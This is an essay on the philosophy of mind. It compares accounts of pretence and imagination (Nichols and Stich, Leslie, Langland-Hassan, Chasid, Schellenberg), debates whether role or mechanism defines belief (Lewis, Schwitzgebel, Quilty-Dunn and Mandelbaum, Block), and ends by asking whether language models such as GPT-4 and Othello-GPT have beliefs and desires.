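Nichols and Stich explain quarantine by keeping "the blue cup is full" out of the pretender's Belief Box throughout the game, so she has nothing to unlearn when it ends. They contrast this with a proposal by Robert Gordon and John Barker, who wrote that a pretender adds the premise to her existing store of beliefs. Taken literally, this would mean that if Stich pretended there was a burglar in his basement, he would believe it, and go on believing it afterwards, while also believing that nobody was there. Gordon and Barker could avoid this by marking the premise as pretence, but that would amount to giving it a separate box.

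Pretence can still influence the mind despite quarantine, since people remember what they pretended. Nichols and Stich cite a 1991 experiment by Alison Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter in which three- and four-year-olds recalled their past pretences almost perfectly, although most of the three-year-olds couldn't report their own earlier false beliefs. So the child can leave the tea party with the true belief that she pretended the blue cup was full. Pretence and imagination can also affect feelings. Abe expected an imaginary monster to scare him, and David Buss and colleagues found in 1992 that men's heart rates rose markedly when they imagined their partners having sex with someone else.

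The theory explains less than its number of boxes suggests, because some boxes name abilities that people clearly have without explaining how they work. The theory relies on the UpDater to determine that the blue cup is no longer empty but is still made of plastic. Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows how people work out which of their beliefs to revise when they learn something new, and that they have no detailed account of the Script Elaborator.

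### What it means to share a code

The boxes produce the quarantine in this account, and they would do so whatever kind of representation they contained. The theory makes a further claim, that pretence and belief share a single code. In the version Nichols and Stich published in 2000, two representations are in the same code if they have the same logical form and get their content in the same way.

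Logical form is the structure that matters for inference. When someone pretends that Hamlet is the Prince of Denmark, her representation has the same form as her belief that Charles is the Prince of Wales. The second condition is that pretence representations must get their content in the same way as beliefs, so whatever makes one of the child's beliefs a belief about cups must also make the corresponding pretence representation about cups.

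Nichols and Stich argue that if both conditions hold, any mechanism that works on both boxes will treat matching representations alike. This would explain why the child draws the same conclusion about pretend tea as she would about real tea. They suggest the single code as an attractive possibility, and its support is mainly that it makes this explanation simple. Leslie had rejected a separate code for a similar reason, because it would make it harder to explain how children use their general knowledge in a game. But a mind that could translate between two codes could draw the same inferences, so watching people reason in games cannot show that they have only one code.

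Pretence with props is a harder case, because it isn't obvious what form the representation has. If a student who talks into a banana has the representation "this banana is a telephone", she might infer that some telephones can be peeled. Nichols and Stich asked several students holding the banana whether they were pretending that you could sometimes peel or eat a telephone, and the students said they weren't. Nichols and Stich suggest that the representation is instead "this is a telephone", where "this" refers to the banana without describing it as one. Beliefs can have that form too, as when someone thinks "that's going to explode", so the suggestion fits a single code. The students' answers support this suggestion only weakly, because the UpDater could equally have removed the belief that the thing in their hands could be peeled.

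Beliefs and pretences could share a code and a mechanism and still be treated differently. Nichols and Stich mention an experiment in which Ziva Kunda gave people evidence that caffeine was bad for them, and heavy users were much less likely to believe it than light users. They allow that what people want to be true may affect the UpDater a good deal when it works on beliefs but much less when it works on pretence. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if someone reasoned differently about a belief and a pretence with the same content, the codes might differ or her wishes might have influenced only the belief.

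### Leslie's concept of pretending

Leslie asked why pretending doesn't damage small children's understanding of the world. A two-year-old is still learning what bananas and telephones are, so one might expect her to be confused by treating a banana as a telephone. He answered that the representations she uses in pretence are "decoupled", meaning that they are copies of ordinary representations, without the usual effects. Nichols and Stich agree with him up to this point, and took much of this from him.

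Nichols and Stich disagree with Leslie about the second part of his theory, which says that a child can pretend only if she has a concept of pretending, written PRETEND. According to Leslie, the child at the tea party has a representation in her Belief Box of the form *I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea"*, so she believes something about herself and the tea. Nichols and Stich think she represents, in a separate box, that the cup contains tea.

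Leslie's main argument is that children begin to pretend at the same time as they begin to understand pretence in others, by 18 to 24 months or earlier. If a mother talks into a banana and then hands it to her child, the child takes it and says hello to Daddy. Leslie thinks that to make sense of her mother's behaviour, the child must represent her as pretending that the banana is a telephone, and that the child also needs the concept of pretending when she plays alone.

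He also pointed to parallels between pretending and mental-state verbs. "John believes that the cat is white" can be true whatever colour the cat is, and a child can pretend that a cup is empty whether or not it is. Nichols and Stich reply that the parallel exists because pretending, like believing and wanting, is an attitude to a proposition. If it showed that pretending required the concept PRETEND, it would also show that nobody could want a drink without the concept of wanting.

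Nichols and Stich originally held that a child who joins her mother in pretending that a banana is a telephone needs only to see that her mother is behaving in a way that would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone. Ori Friedman and Leslie objected in 2007 that this description covers some behaviour that isn't pretence and misses some that is, and Stich and Tarzia accept both points. A mother who mistakes an apple-shaped candle for an apple and tries to bite it is behaving in a way that would be appropriate if it were an apple, but she isn't pretending. A girl who pushes a pencil along a table saying "vroom" is pretending that it is a car, though nobody behaves like that with a real car.

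Stich and Tarzia therefore propose instead that pretending is a kind of game. They compare it to watching a video clip and imitating it with whatever is in the room. Someone who has seen a clip of a fire engine might push a pillow across the floor and wail like a siren. An onlooker who had also seen the clip could tell what she was doing without thinking about her mental states. In pretence, the Possible World Box takes the place of the clip, and the player tries to bring about events that resemble its contents in noticeable ways.

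The onlooker can't see into anyone else's Possible World Box, so he has to find a premise that produces matching events in his own. Stich and Tarzia think the smiles, odd voices and exaggerated movements of pretending adults help him find it. A father who yawns hugely and says "Oh, I am so sleepy!" shows that he is playing and reveals the premise of the game. The mother with the candle gives no such signals, so her child has no reason to think she is playing. Their account also covers the girl's game, because what she does with the pencil looks and sounds something like a passing car.

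They go on to argue that the concept PRETEND explains very little. A mother might hold a banana to her ear and talk, point it and say "bang bang", or slide it along the table and say "zoom zoom". The child has to work out that only the first action has to do with telephones, and then know what to do with the banana herself. Friedman and Leslie say that PRETEND is an innate concept of a mental state, supported by special mechanisms in the brain, but none of this explains how the child picks out the right action. Friedman and Leslie also hold that a child can have the concept while knowing very little about pretending, a claim they need to explain the children who thought that Moe was pretending. That makes it even harder to see how the concept could guide her.

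Friedman and Leslie come closest to an answer when they say that *I PRETEND this banana "it is a telephone"* works partly as a high-level command to the system that plans actions. Stich and Tarzia respond that this doesn't explain how the system gets from the command to holding the banana against one's ear. They accept that they have only found a gap and haven't shown that nobody can fill it, but say that they are comparing the two theories as they stand. Leslie could, for example, adopt the Possible World Box and keep his concept as well. Stich and Tarzia's own theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't explain how a toddler picks the right premise from all those that would make her father's behaviour look familiar. So their criticism shows that having the concept isn't enough for pretending, but it leaves open whether toddlers have it.

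### Pretending with beliefs and desires alone

Both theories assume that the child at the tea party represents the blue cup as full, with that representation either kept in a separate box or placed in quotation marks. Langland-Hassan denies that she has to represent it that way. He argues that pretending takes only ordinary beliefs and desires, and that imagining is a form of believing. The table compares his account of the tea party with Nichols and Stich's.

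| What the experimenter does | With a Possible World Box | With beliefs and desires only |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a tea party | "We are having a tea party" enters the box | The child believes that a game has begun in which they act as if they were at a tea party, and wants to play |
| Pretends to fill both cups | "Both cups are full" enters the box | She believes that if there had been tea in the bottle, both cups would now be full, and that she should act as if they were |
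| Upends the green cup | "The green cup is empty" enters the box, and "the blue cup is full" stays there | She believes that if both cups had been full, the green one would now be empty and the blue one still full |
| Asks which cup is empty | She forms a belief about what would be so if the tea party were real, and points to the green cup | She believes that she should act as if the green cup were empty, and points to it |

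Nothing in the right-hand column conflicts with the child's belief that both cups are empty, so nothing needs to be quarantined. Langland-Hassan admits it may sound odd that someone can imagine the blue cup is full without having any mental state with that content. But Bob can insinuate that the governor is a crook, and nobody thinks this requires a special attitude of insinuating with its own box. He can do this because he wants his listener to believe that the governor is a crook.

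Langland-Hassan also points out that his account uses only part of the machinery in Nichols and Stich's account. Nichols and Stich agree that the child needs beliefs about how tea parties go, and that she finally acts on a belief about what would be the case if this tea party were real. But they think she gets this belief through the Possible World Box.

His main argument is that the box is either unnecessary or no help. Suppose someone wonders what would happen if the Chicago Cubs won the World Series. If she already believes that winning teams get a parade, she can infer that the Cubs would get one, without first representing them as having won. If she has no beliefs about what happens to winning teams, putting "the Cubs have won" into a box won't give her any.

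This argument concerns what information the person has. But Nichols and Stich also describe the box as a workspace, and someone can have all the relevant information without having put it together. Langland-Hassan considers a version of this objection in which the box serves to focus attention. He answers that we also need to focus on questions that aren't hypothetical, such as which of our old classmates is most likely to be a lawyer by now, and that whatever lets us do that will also let us focus on the question about the Cubs.

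That works for a single question. A long game is harder to explain, because the child has to remember everything she and the experimenter have pretended so far and reason from it about what happens next. Langland-Hassan thinks she can store this as a set of ordinary beliefs about the game. But those beliefs would have to combine freely to yield conclusions about the game, while "we are acting as if the blue cup is full" must never lead her to try to drink from it. Beliefs with such distinctive effects would count as a box in Nichols and Stich's sense, since they allow for boxes within boxes. So for long games, the two accounts may differ less than the table suggests. They would still differ on whether the child ever represents simply that the cup is full.

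Stich and Tarzia expect the theory to have trouble explaining autism, because autistic people often have difficulty both with pretending and with attributing mental states to others. Langland-Hassan leaves that evidence for another occasion, along with people's emotions about things they merely imagine. He also concedes that a mind could contain a mechanism it doesn't strictly need, and that evidence of one ability being impaired while another is intact might reveal it.

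### Daydreams and familiar films

In *Explaining Imagination* (2020), Langland-Hassan extended his account from pretence to imagination in general. He holds that an imagining can be a judgment, a desire or a decision, depending on the case. For example, someone who reads a novel in which Bernie Sanders is President imagines that he is President by judging that this is true in the novel. Chasid argues in *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining* that this account can't be true of all imagining, and that one kind of counterexample is enough to refute it.

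Chasid begins with imaginings that come to mind unprompted. A person might find herself imagining that two dice on the table are chatting, or that a week in Fiji lasts five days. If this were a judgment, it would be correct or mistaken, she would have some reason for it, however bad, and it would create some tension with her other beliefs. She would also be able to say what she had judged. Chasid thinks such imaginings have none of these features, and that the person can report what she imagined but not any judgment she made.

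The reductionist's best option is probably to say that she judged that dice could chat, though they actually don't. Chasid replies that people often imagine things they consider impossible. Experiments have found that even children say there couldn't be a flying pig, yet they have no trouble imagining one. He adds that someone who daydreams that gazing at three new moons in a row prevents cancer may feel cheerful, but judging this to be barely possible wouldn't cheer anyone up.

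The last point depends on the example. Langland-Hassan allows that judgments can come with mental images, and an image might account for the feeling. Chasid notes that some of his imaginings can't be pictured, including the one about the moons. But it is also hardest to be confident that people would feel anything about those. A daydream about driving a fast car is more likely to be exciting, but it is full of images.

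His argument from fiction is stronger. In David Fincher's film *The Game*, Nicholas Van Orton appears to shoot his brother dead by mistake and to be about to kill himself. Viewers later learn that the brother is alive and that Van Orton won't die. Someone watching the film a second time knows this from the start but may still be dismayed by the shooting. If imagining that the brother is dead were judging that he is dead in the film, she couldn't be imagining it, because she knows he survives.

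A reductionist could say instead that she judges that the film is presenting the brother as dead at this point. Chasid answers that, to produce dismay, this judgment would have to be combined with a desire that the film not present him as dead at this point, and only a different edit of the scene could satisfy that desire. Yet the later scene, in which he turns out to be alive, relieves the viewer. Chasid concludes that her dismay comes from a distinct state of imagining, combined with a desire, or something like one, that the brother should live. Her beliefs about the plot stay the same through both scenes, and her feelings change with what she imagines.

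Langland-Hassan explains emotions about fiction by appealing to norms for engaging with it, which call for us to respond as we would to similar events in real life. Chasid objects that no such norms govern daydreams, which also stir emotions. A reductionist might also suggest that the viewer is reacting to the gunshot and the actors' faces, with no further attitude involved. That could be true of films, but it doesn't explain how we respond to books. A reader who knows that the wizard Saruman in *The Lord of the Rings* will turn out to be evil can still imagine him as good in the early chapters, when all she has in front of her is print.

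Chasid nevertheless grants that some pretending and some conditional reasoning may need only beliefs and desires. If so, the tea party is poor evidence that imagining is a separate attitude, and daydreams and novels are better evidence, even though the tea party did more than any other example to persuade people.

### Immersion

Schellenberg, in *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion* (2013), argues that belief and imagination lie on a continuum, whereas the accounts discussed so far treat them as either two attitudes or one. Her reason is immersion, in which people become absorbed in what they imagine. She uses a minimal notion of belief, as a state of taking something to be true. Someone who fantasises about life in the twenty-fourth century needn't take it to be true that she lives then. But Schellenberg argues that an immersed person can come very close to taking what she imagines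 to be true, and that a theory that strictly separates beliefs from imaginings can't account for her state.

She doesn't think the distinction disappears, even in play. Like O'Brien, she holds that pretenders need beliefs about their real surroundings to act out what they imagine. She also accepts that imagining has its own role in the mind, and claims only that it isn't completely cut off from belief.

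One objection is that immersion may vary only in how much attention people give to what they imagine and how strongly they feel about it, while the attitude stays the same. Schellenberg's discussion of a cinema viewer lends this some support. When a tiger leaps from the screen, it seems to the viewer for a moment that a real one is jumping at her, and she recoils. Schellenberg denies that this response has to involve imagination and suggests that it may be a low-level reaction, which the brain processes differently from intentional action. Recoiling is the kind of behaviour that makes absorbed people look as if they half believe what they see. Without the recoil, the viewer is frightened but stays in her seat and knows that she is watching a film.

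A better test would compare people who have equally strong desires but are immersed to different degrees. If immersion brings people closer to belief, a hungry child who is deeply absorbed in a game with mud pies should be more inclined to take a real bite than an equally hungry child who is only half playing. If she isn't, the absorption has probably changed something other than her attitude. A theory with separate boxes for belief and imagination doesn't rule out that she would be more inclined to bite, since a state could have some of the causal properties typical of each. The students' denials that they ever confused the game with reality don't help to decide the matter, because people acting out a restaurant on camera, with a syllabus for a menu, are unlikely to be very deeply immersed.

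## Arguments over whether role or mechanism defines an attitude

Nichols and Stich's theory of pretence describes both what a pretender's representations do and the machinery that handles them. Philosophers disagree about which of the two makes a state an imagining rather than a belief. The answer makes little practical difference for humans, because we have both, but it matters for a creature that shares only one of them with us.

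*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) gives the best-known version of analytic functionalism, which says that "belief" means whatever state has the causal role described by everyday generalisations about the mind. Psychofunctionalists also define belief by its causal role, but they take the role from the best scientific psychology. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) combines psychofunctionalism with representationalism, the view, also held by Fodor, that belief is a relation to a mental representation.

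Their main target is Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. A superficialist about belief thinks that what someone believes depends only on facts near the surface. For Schwitzgebel, these are facts about what she is disposed to do, feel and infer. Her brain states and the low-level organisation of her mind matter only insofar as they give her these dispositions.

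### How Lewis extracts a role

Lewis explains his method with a detective story. A detective tells a household that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb, and X gave Z a lead pipe. Nobody has heard these names before, but the story gives them a meaning, because X is whoever did what the detective says X did, and likewise for Y and Z. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and no other three people did, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

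The detective could have left out the names and said that there are three people, of whom the first was Body's partner, the second set the bomb, and so on. Philosophers call this kind of statement a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who introduced the technique.

Lewis treats mental words like the detective's names. He would collect all the platitudes about the mind, which are generalisations that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. The table gives five simplified platitudes about belief, imagination and desire, first in ordinary words and then with the variables B, I and D in place of the mental words. Each variable stands for an unknown relation between a person and a proposition. Lewis recommends treating belief as one such relation, much as temperature relates objects to numbers, rather than as a separate state for each thing someone can believe.

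| In ordinary words | With variables |
|---|---|
| 1. If p is plainly the case in front of her open eyes, she tends to believe that p | If p is plainly the case in front of her open eyes, she tends to bear B to p |
| 2. If she believes that p, and that if p then q, she tends to believe that q | If she bears B to p, and to "if p then q", she tends to bear B to q |
| 3. If she imagines that p, and that if p then q, she tends to imagine that q | If she bears I to p, and to "if p then q", she tends to bear I to q |
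| 4. If she wants to imagine that p, she usually does, whatever is in front of her | If she bears D to "I bear I to p", she usually comes to bear I to p, whatever is in front of her |
| 5. If she wants q, and believes that doing a would bring about q, she tends to do a | If she bears D to q, and B to "doing a would bring about q", she tends to do a |

Let T(B, I, D) stand for everything in the right-hand column. The Ramsey sentence is then ∃B ∃I ∃D T(B, I, D), which means that some three relations fit the column. We can now define belief without using any mental words:

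x believes that p if and only if ∃B ∃I ∃D [T(B, I, D) and x bears B to p].

Imagining and wanting are defined in the same way, except that x bears I or D to p, respectively. Lewis adds that only one set of three relations may fit. If two sets fitted equally well, "belief" would name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons.

This condition shows which platitudes distinguish belief from imagination. Rows 2 and 3 have the same form, so if T contained only those rows, we could swap B and I and T would still be true, and nothing would make one of them belief and the other imagination. Rows 1, 4 and 5 prevent the swap because they concern how the states arise and how they lead to action. If beliefs and imaginings share a code and the same inference mechanisms, as Nichols and Stich propose, then a definition of this kind has to rely heavily on rows 1, 4 and 5.

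Some of the platitudes may be false, so Lewis requires only that most of them be true. Y can still be Peacock even if the detective is wrong about when Y went to the attic. The same tolerance is useful if some people can't imagine anything. They wouldn't fit rows 3 and 4 as the rest of us do, but it would be absurd to conclude that they have no beliefs.

### Why belief and desire come together

Row 5 mentions both belief and desire. The two produce behaviour together (the holism of the mental), so behaviour alone doesn't reveal either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene may leave without an umbrella although he expects rain, because he enjoys singing in it. He would do the same if he expected sunshine and wanted to stay dry.

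The motivational view defines belief in terms of desire. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines belief this way and also defines desire in terms of belief. Roughly, someone wants a thing if she is disposed to do what would bring it about if her beliefs were true.

We can identify a person's beliefs and desires together without circularity, much as we can solve two equations with two unknowns. We can't work out x from x + y = 10 alone, but if we also know that x − y = 2, we can work out that x is 6 and y is 4. Similarly, Gene's leaving without an umbrella fits several combinations of belief and desire, but most of them won't fit the rest of what he does. The fixed-desire comparison takes a person's desires as given, so we can make it only after identifying them in this way.

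For Lewis, mental terms therefore apply together or not at all. If nothing in a creature comes close to playing the roles that the platitudes describe, none of the terms applies to it. A machine that stored a great deal of information but had nothing resembling desires would probably have no beliefs either, since storing information is only a small part of belief's role.

### Platitudes or experiments

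A psychofunctionalist can use the same method with a scientific theory as T, which may then include effects that almost nobody would consider platitudes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs pointlessly, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Those paid $1 later reported liking the task more than those paid $20 did.

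On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation, $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, but $1 didn't. The people who got $1 believed that they were good but had evidence that they had lied for almost nothing. They relieved the resulting discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that general laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what the relation of believing is, and that one of these laws is that people change their beliefs to relieve this kind of discomfort. Such a law might help to separate belief from imagination. Someone who believes that her cult is wonderful finds evidence against it painful, but someone who merely imagines belonging to a wonderful cult has little reason to mind such evidence.

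One objection is that a scientific theory could depart so far from everyday psychology that it would no longer be about the same attitudes. If psychologists found that the state behind our actions had few of the features we associate with belief, they might have discovered something else.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also use experiments to argue that beliefs have an internal structure. In a 1956 study, people told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by arguing that the second group's belief about the task contained negations, which take extra time to process. A dispositionalist, who thinks that believing is just having certain dispositions, could say that the second group had a disposition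 to sort slowly, but this would only restate the result.

Schwitzgebel does not object to research on such structures, but he denies that belief consists in them. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in the brain makes an extravert outgoing, but anyone with the same pattern of dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was in her head. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he accuses representationalists of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for its real architecture.

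The sorting experiment is good evidence that human beliefs have structure, but it can't show that belief requires such structure, because all the participants were human. To reach that conclusion, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on a further principle, that the nature of belief is whatever figures in the best scientific explanation of what beliefs do. This principle is reasonable for water, which turned out to be H2O, but the two sides disagree about whether belief is like water or like extraversion.

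Schwitzgebel defends his view on practical grounds. Suppose we said that people with our architecture "believe" things, while people with the same dispositions and a different architecture "schmelieve" them. We would soon want a third word for what they have in common, because we mostly care about what our friends will do, feel and conclude. He thinks the third word would be the most useful, and that "believe" already has this broader meaning. He is probably right about ordinary conversation, though a psychologist trying to explain the sorting times would still need the narrower word.

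### Human effects with a different mechanism

Suppose Nichols and Stich are right that humans use a single inference mechanism for both belief and imagination. Now imagine an alien called Iris, who takes an umbrella when she believes it is raining but not when she only supposes it is. She enjoys novels without taking them to be true. But her beliefs are like sentences and her imaginings are like miniature stage sets, and each kind has its own inference mechanism. The two mechanisms happen to reach the same conclusions that our single one would.

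Lewis would say that Iris both believes and imagines, since the platitudes are as true of her as of us. He allows that different states may occupy the same role in different species. Schwitzgebel would agree, as long as Iris also has the right experiences, such as surprise when she steps outside and finds it dry. He describes a similar alien who recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees and would buy a pair only as a joke. He thinks most of us would say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

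The psychofunctionalist's answer depends on what the best theory of human psychology includes. If its account of belief and imagination includes a shared inference mechanism, Iris strictly has neither. If it describes only which conclusions people draw, she may have both. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could accept her sentence-like beliefs if those also obeyed the laws they propose for belief. Her imaginings are a harder case for them because, like Fodor, they treat different attitudes to the same content as different relations to one representation. But Iris uses one representation when she imagines that it is raining and a different one when she later believes it.

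In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argues that every version of functionalism either attributes mental states to things that lack them, which he calls liberalism, or denies mental states to things that have them, which he calls chauvinism. To illustrate liberalism, he takes a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and an "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recorder could satisfy the Ramsey sentence of this theory without feeling anything. A fairly simple robot could probably also satisfy the five rows of the table.

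An analytic functionalist can reply that everyday psychology contains far more than five platitudes. But this doesn't answer another of Block's examples, in which an artificial human body is connected by radio to a billion people in China. Each person follows one trivial rule, such as sending a certain signal and changing the letter on a satellite display when a particular letter and input appear. For an hour, the whole system goes from one state to the next exactly as you would, so any further platitudes that fit you would also fit it. Yet Block doubts that it has any mental states, especially feelings.

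*Four Challenges to Functionalism* admits that the story is unrealistic, since China has too few people and they would get bored. But the story is intelligible, and if the system has no mental states like ours, then almost every kind of functionalism is false.

A psychofunctionalist may be able to exclude the billion people, because the way they pass signals need not match how humans process information. But requiring that match could also exclude Iris, which Block would call chauvinism. Some psychofunctionalists accept this result and say that only creatures with a psychology like ours share our mental states.

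The intuition behind Block's example is strongest for feelings, so it counts against role accounts of some attitudes more than others. Many people find it obvious that the system in China couldn't be frightened by an imagined fall. It is less obvious that the system couldn't suppose that it is raining and work out what would follow, as Carla does when she plans her fire drill. Schwitzgebel avoids much of the objection by counting experience as part of the surface. On his view, a system that behaved like us but experienced nothing would be at best an in-between case of a believer. The disadvantage is that nobody could be confident that Iris believes anything without knowing whether she is conscious.

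### The human mechanism with different effects

Otto has the same single code, boxes and inference mechanisms as we do, but the connections from his boxes to action are swapped. When he sees rain, a representation of rain enters the box where our beliefs go, but in Otto that box affects only how he plays. When he decides to suppose that it is raining, a representation of rain enters the other box, and he fetches an umbrella.

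No choice of B and I makes all five rows true of Otto. If B is his relation to the contents of the first box, row 5 is false, since those contents don't guide what he does to get what he wants. If B is his relation to the contents of the second box, rows 1 and 4 are false. The first choice does better if every row counts equally, but much of what we ordinarily say about belief and desire depends on row 5. If neither choice comes close enough to making all five rows true, Otto has no beliefs, imaginings or desires on Lewis's account.

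Schwitzgebel would probably call Otto an in-between case. Otto lacks many of the dispositions of someone who believes it is raining, but he draws the right conclusions from what he sees, and he may feel surprised when it turns out not to be raining. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have more reason to count the contents of the first box as beliefs, because Otto acquires, stores and changes them as we do our beliefs. But they also expect a theory of belief to explain how beliefs cause behaviour, and the contents of this box hardly affect what Otto does. Velleman thinks belief differs from imagination in the mechanisms that produce and regulate it, so he should say that Otto believes what he sees, however little he acts on it.

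But if everything inside Otto worked as it does in us, he would behave as we do in the same circumstances. He can behave differently only because his connections to action are different, and one could reasonably count those connections as part of the mechanism. So when we say that he has the human mechanism, we mean only the part that comes before them.

Iris, too, has the human profile of effects only if we ignore some details. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that people who have stored the belief that there are eight planets will agree to it faster than to the claim that there are fewer than 127, which they have to infer. Iris's separate mechanisms might make the same inference at different speeds, depending on whether she believed the premises or imagined them. If her role includes how long her inferences take, it would then differ from ours.

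Role and mechanism therefore overlap, and we don't have to choose between them. We often describe a mechanism by what it does, as Nichols and Stich do with the UpDater. A role can also include internal effects, as it does for Lewis, whose platitudes connect mental states to one another, and for Schwitzgebel, who includes dispositions to draw conclusions. Only a strict behaviourist would limit the role to outward behaviour. Much of the dispute is about how detailed the description of a role should be, and whether common sense or science should supply it.

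The dispute is also over whether a belief is the role or the state that occupies it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that a disposition by itself doesn't cause anything. Fragility doesn't break a glass unless something hits it, whereas one belief can cause another when we make an inference. They list Lewis among the dispositionalists, but this objection has little force against him because he uses the role to pick out a state, which he expects to be neural, and that state can be a cause.

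Velleman's view does not clearly define belief by either role or mechanism. He says that the mechanisms behind belief have the function of getting things right, meaning that this is what they are for, though they may often fail at it. Neither the present effects of a person's mental states nor the structure of the mechanisms behind them determines what those mechanisms are for. That may depend on how she came to have them, which Schwitzgebel thinks is irrelevant to belief.

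### What a non-human believer would need

Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that fetches pills from a drawer. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away, it still goes to the drawer, and on finding it empty, asks who moved them. It would be natural to say that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer. We might test whether it could also suppose something by asking it to suppose that the pills are in the fridge. The robot should work out that it would have to go to the kitchen, but it should still go to the drawer when the pills are due.

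For an analytic functionalist, the robot would need internal states that reliably produced this contrast in many kinds of situation. Its beliefs would have to respond to what it perceived, but its suppositions would not. It would also need something that played the role of desire for its beliefs to combine with, though it wouldn't matter how its circuits produced any of these effects.

Schwitzgebel would require both the same kind of reliable pattern and conscious experience before calling the robot a full believer. For machines whose consciousness is in doubt, he proposes the term "belief*", which covers the dispositions to act and infer but implies nothing about experience. We could define "imagining*" in the same way. It would be a good substitute for supposing, but a poorer one for the kind of imagining that makes a reader anxious about a character.

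A strict psychofunctionalist would ask whether the robot's states obeyed the laws psychologists had found for human belief and imagination. For example, the robot might have to become more attached to a claim after repeating it for a small reward, while staying indifferent to one it had only supposed. A psychofunctionalist who found this chauvinistic could use a less detailed theory that also covered other species, but would then need a reason to keep some laws and leave out others.

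A representationalist like Quilty-Dunn or Mandelbaum would look for a structured representation that the pills are in the fridge. The robot would have to be able to stand in one relation to that representation when it believed the pills were there and in another when it only supposed so. It would be enough for the robot to keep beliefs and suppositions in separate "boxes", or to mark them in a way that affected how it used them. To check this, an engineer would have to examine the robot's internal states, and probably change some of them to see what happened.

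## Arguments over whether language models have beliefs and desires

A fixed-desire comparison only works if the subject wants something. Ana and Ben both want to stay dry, so we can compare what each does about the rain. A chatbot can't get wet, so if it recommends an umbrella after reading that it is raining in Oslo, the desire to stay dry is the user's. The chatbot might want to help the user, or to do whatever the prompt asks. It might also want nothing and just produce text that resembles good advice, in which case there are no desires to hold fixed.

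Several arguments that models do have desires rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are its best-known defenders. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that, roughly, a good explanation has to be simpler than its rivals and predict what the system would do in many other circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. Cell biology might explain why someone buys a coffee, but her wanting one is a far simpler explanation.

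### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a view on which models have no desires. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. On this view, a model's words have meaning only because people meant something by them first. In the same way, a photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to him even if the copier ran by accident, because the person who wrote the original was referring to him.

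Lederman and Mahowald think Gopnik's view can explain new sentences, which seem to be a problem for it. They imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data. It might turn a sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This new sentence is false, but it is meaningful because its words and grammar come from human texts.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name, and give true facts about the person without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, took part in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before.

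Lederman and Mahowald then look for a human intention that could have made "Marion Starlight" refer to Robespierre. One candidate is the intention of the people who rated the model's answers in training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without that training could use a name in the same way. Another is the developers' intention, but they might have built an identical model just to measure how probable sentences are. The user's intention also fails to explain the reference, because a random process might have produced the same prompt. They consider the reader's intention the most promising candidate, but a reader could understand the same words if wind had formed them in sand, where they would mean nothing. The simplest explanation may be that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence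 should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

The main problem with this explanation is that GPT-4 may not have picked anybody. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about the game of Twenty Questions. A chatbot can write that it has thought of an object and answer every question consistently, but if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Similarly, GPT-4 could have written "born in the 18th century" with no one in mind, and then added details that fitted. Its text credits Starlight with a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, the French commoners, and the most famous such pamphlet was by the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 had no one in mind, because Robespierre published pamphlets too.

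We could test this by stopping the model after its first sentence and generating the rest many times. If it had picked Robespierre, nearly all the continuations should describe him. If some describe Danton or Marie Antoinette, it probably hadn't picked anyone yet. The name could still come to refer to Robespierre by the end, since people also make up stories as they go along, but the intention would then explain less of the text. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the example is also evidence for representational states that fall short of beliefs and desires. If the model simply connected the new name with what it had learned about Robespierre, that would explain a lot without any desire. The argument is therefore better evidence that models have representations than that they have desires.

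### An Othello board and a divided sum

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think models do represent the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers could use a probe to determine from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They also left a quarter of the possible games out of its training, and the model played just as well in those games.

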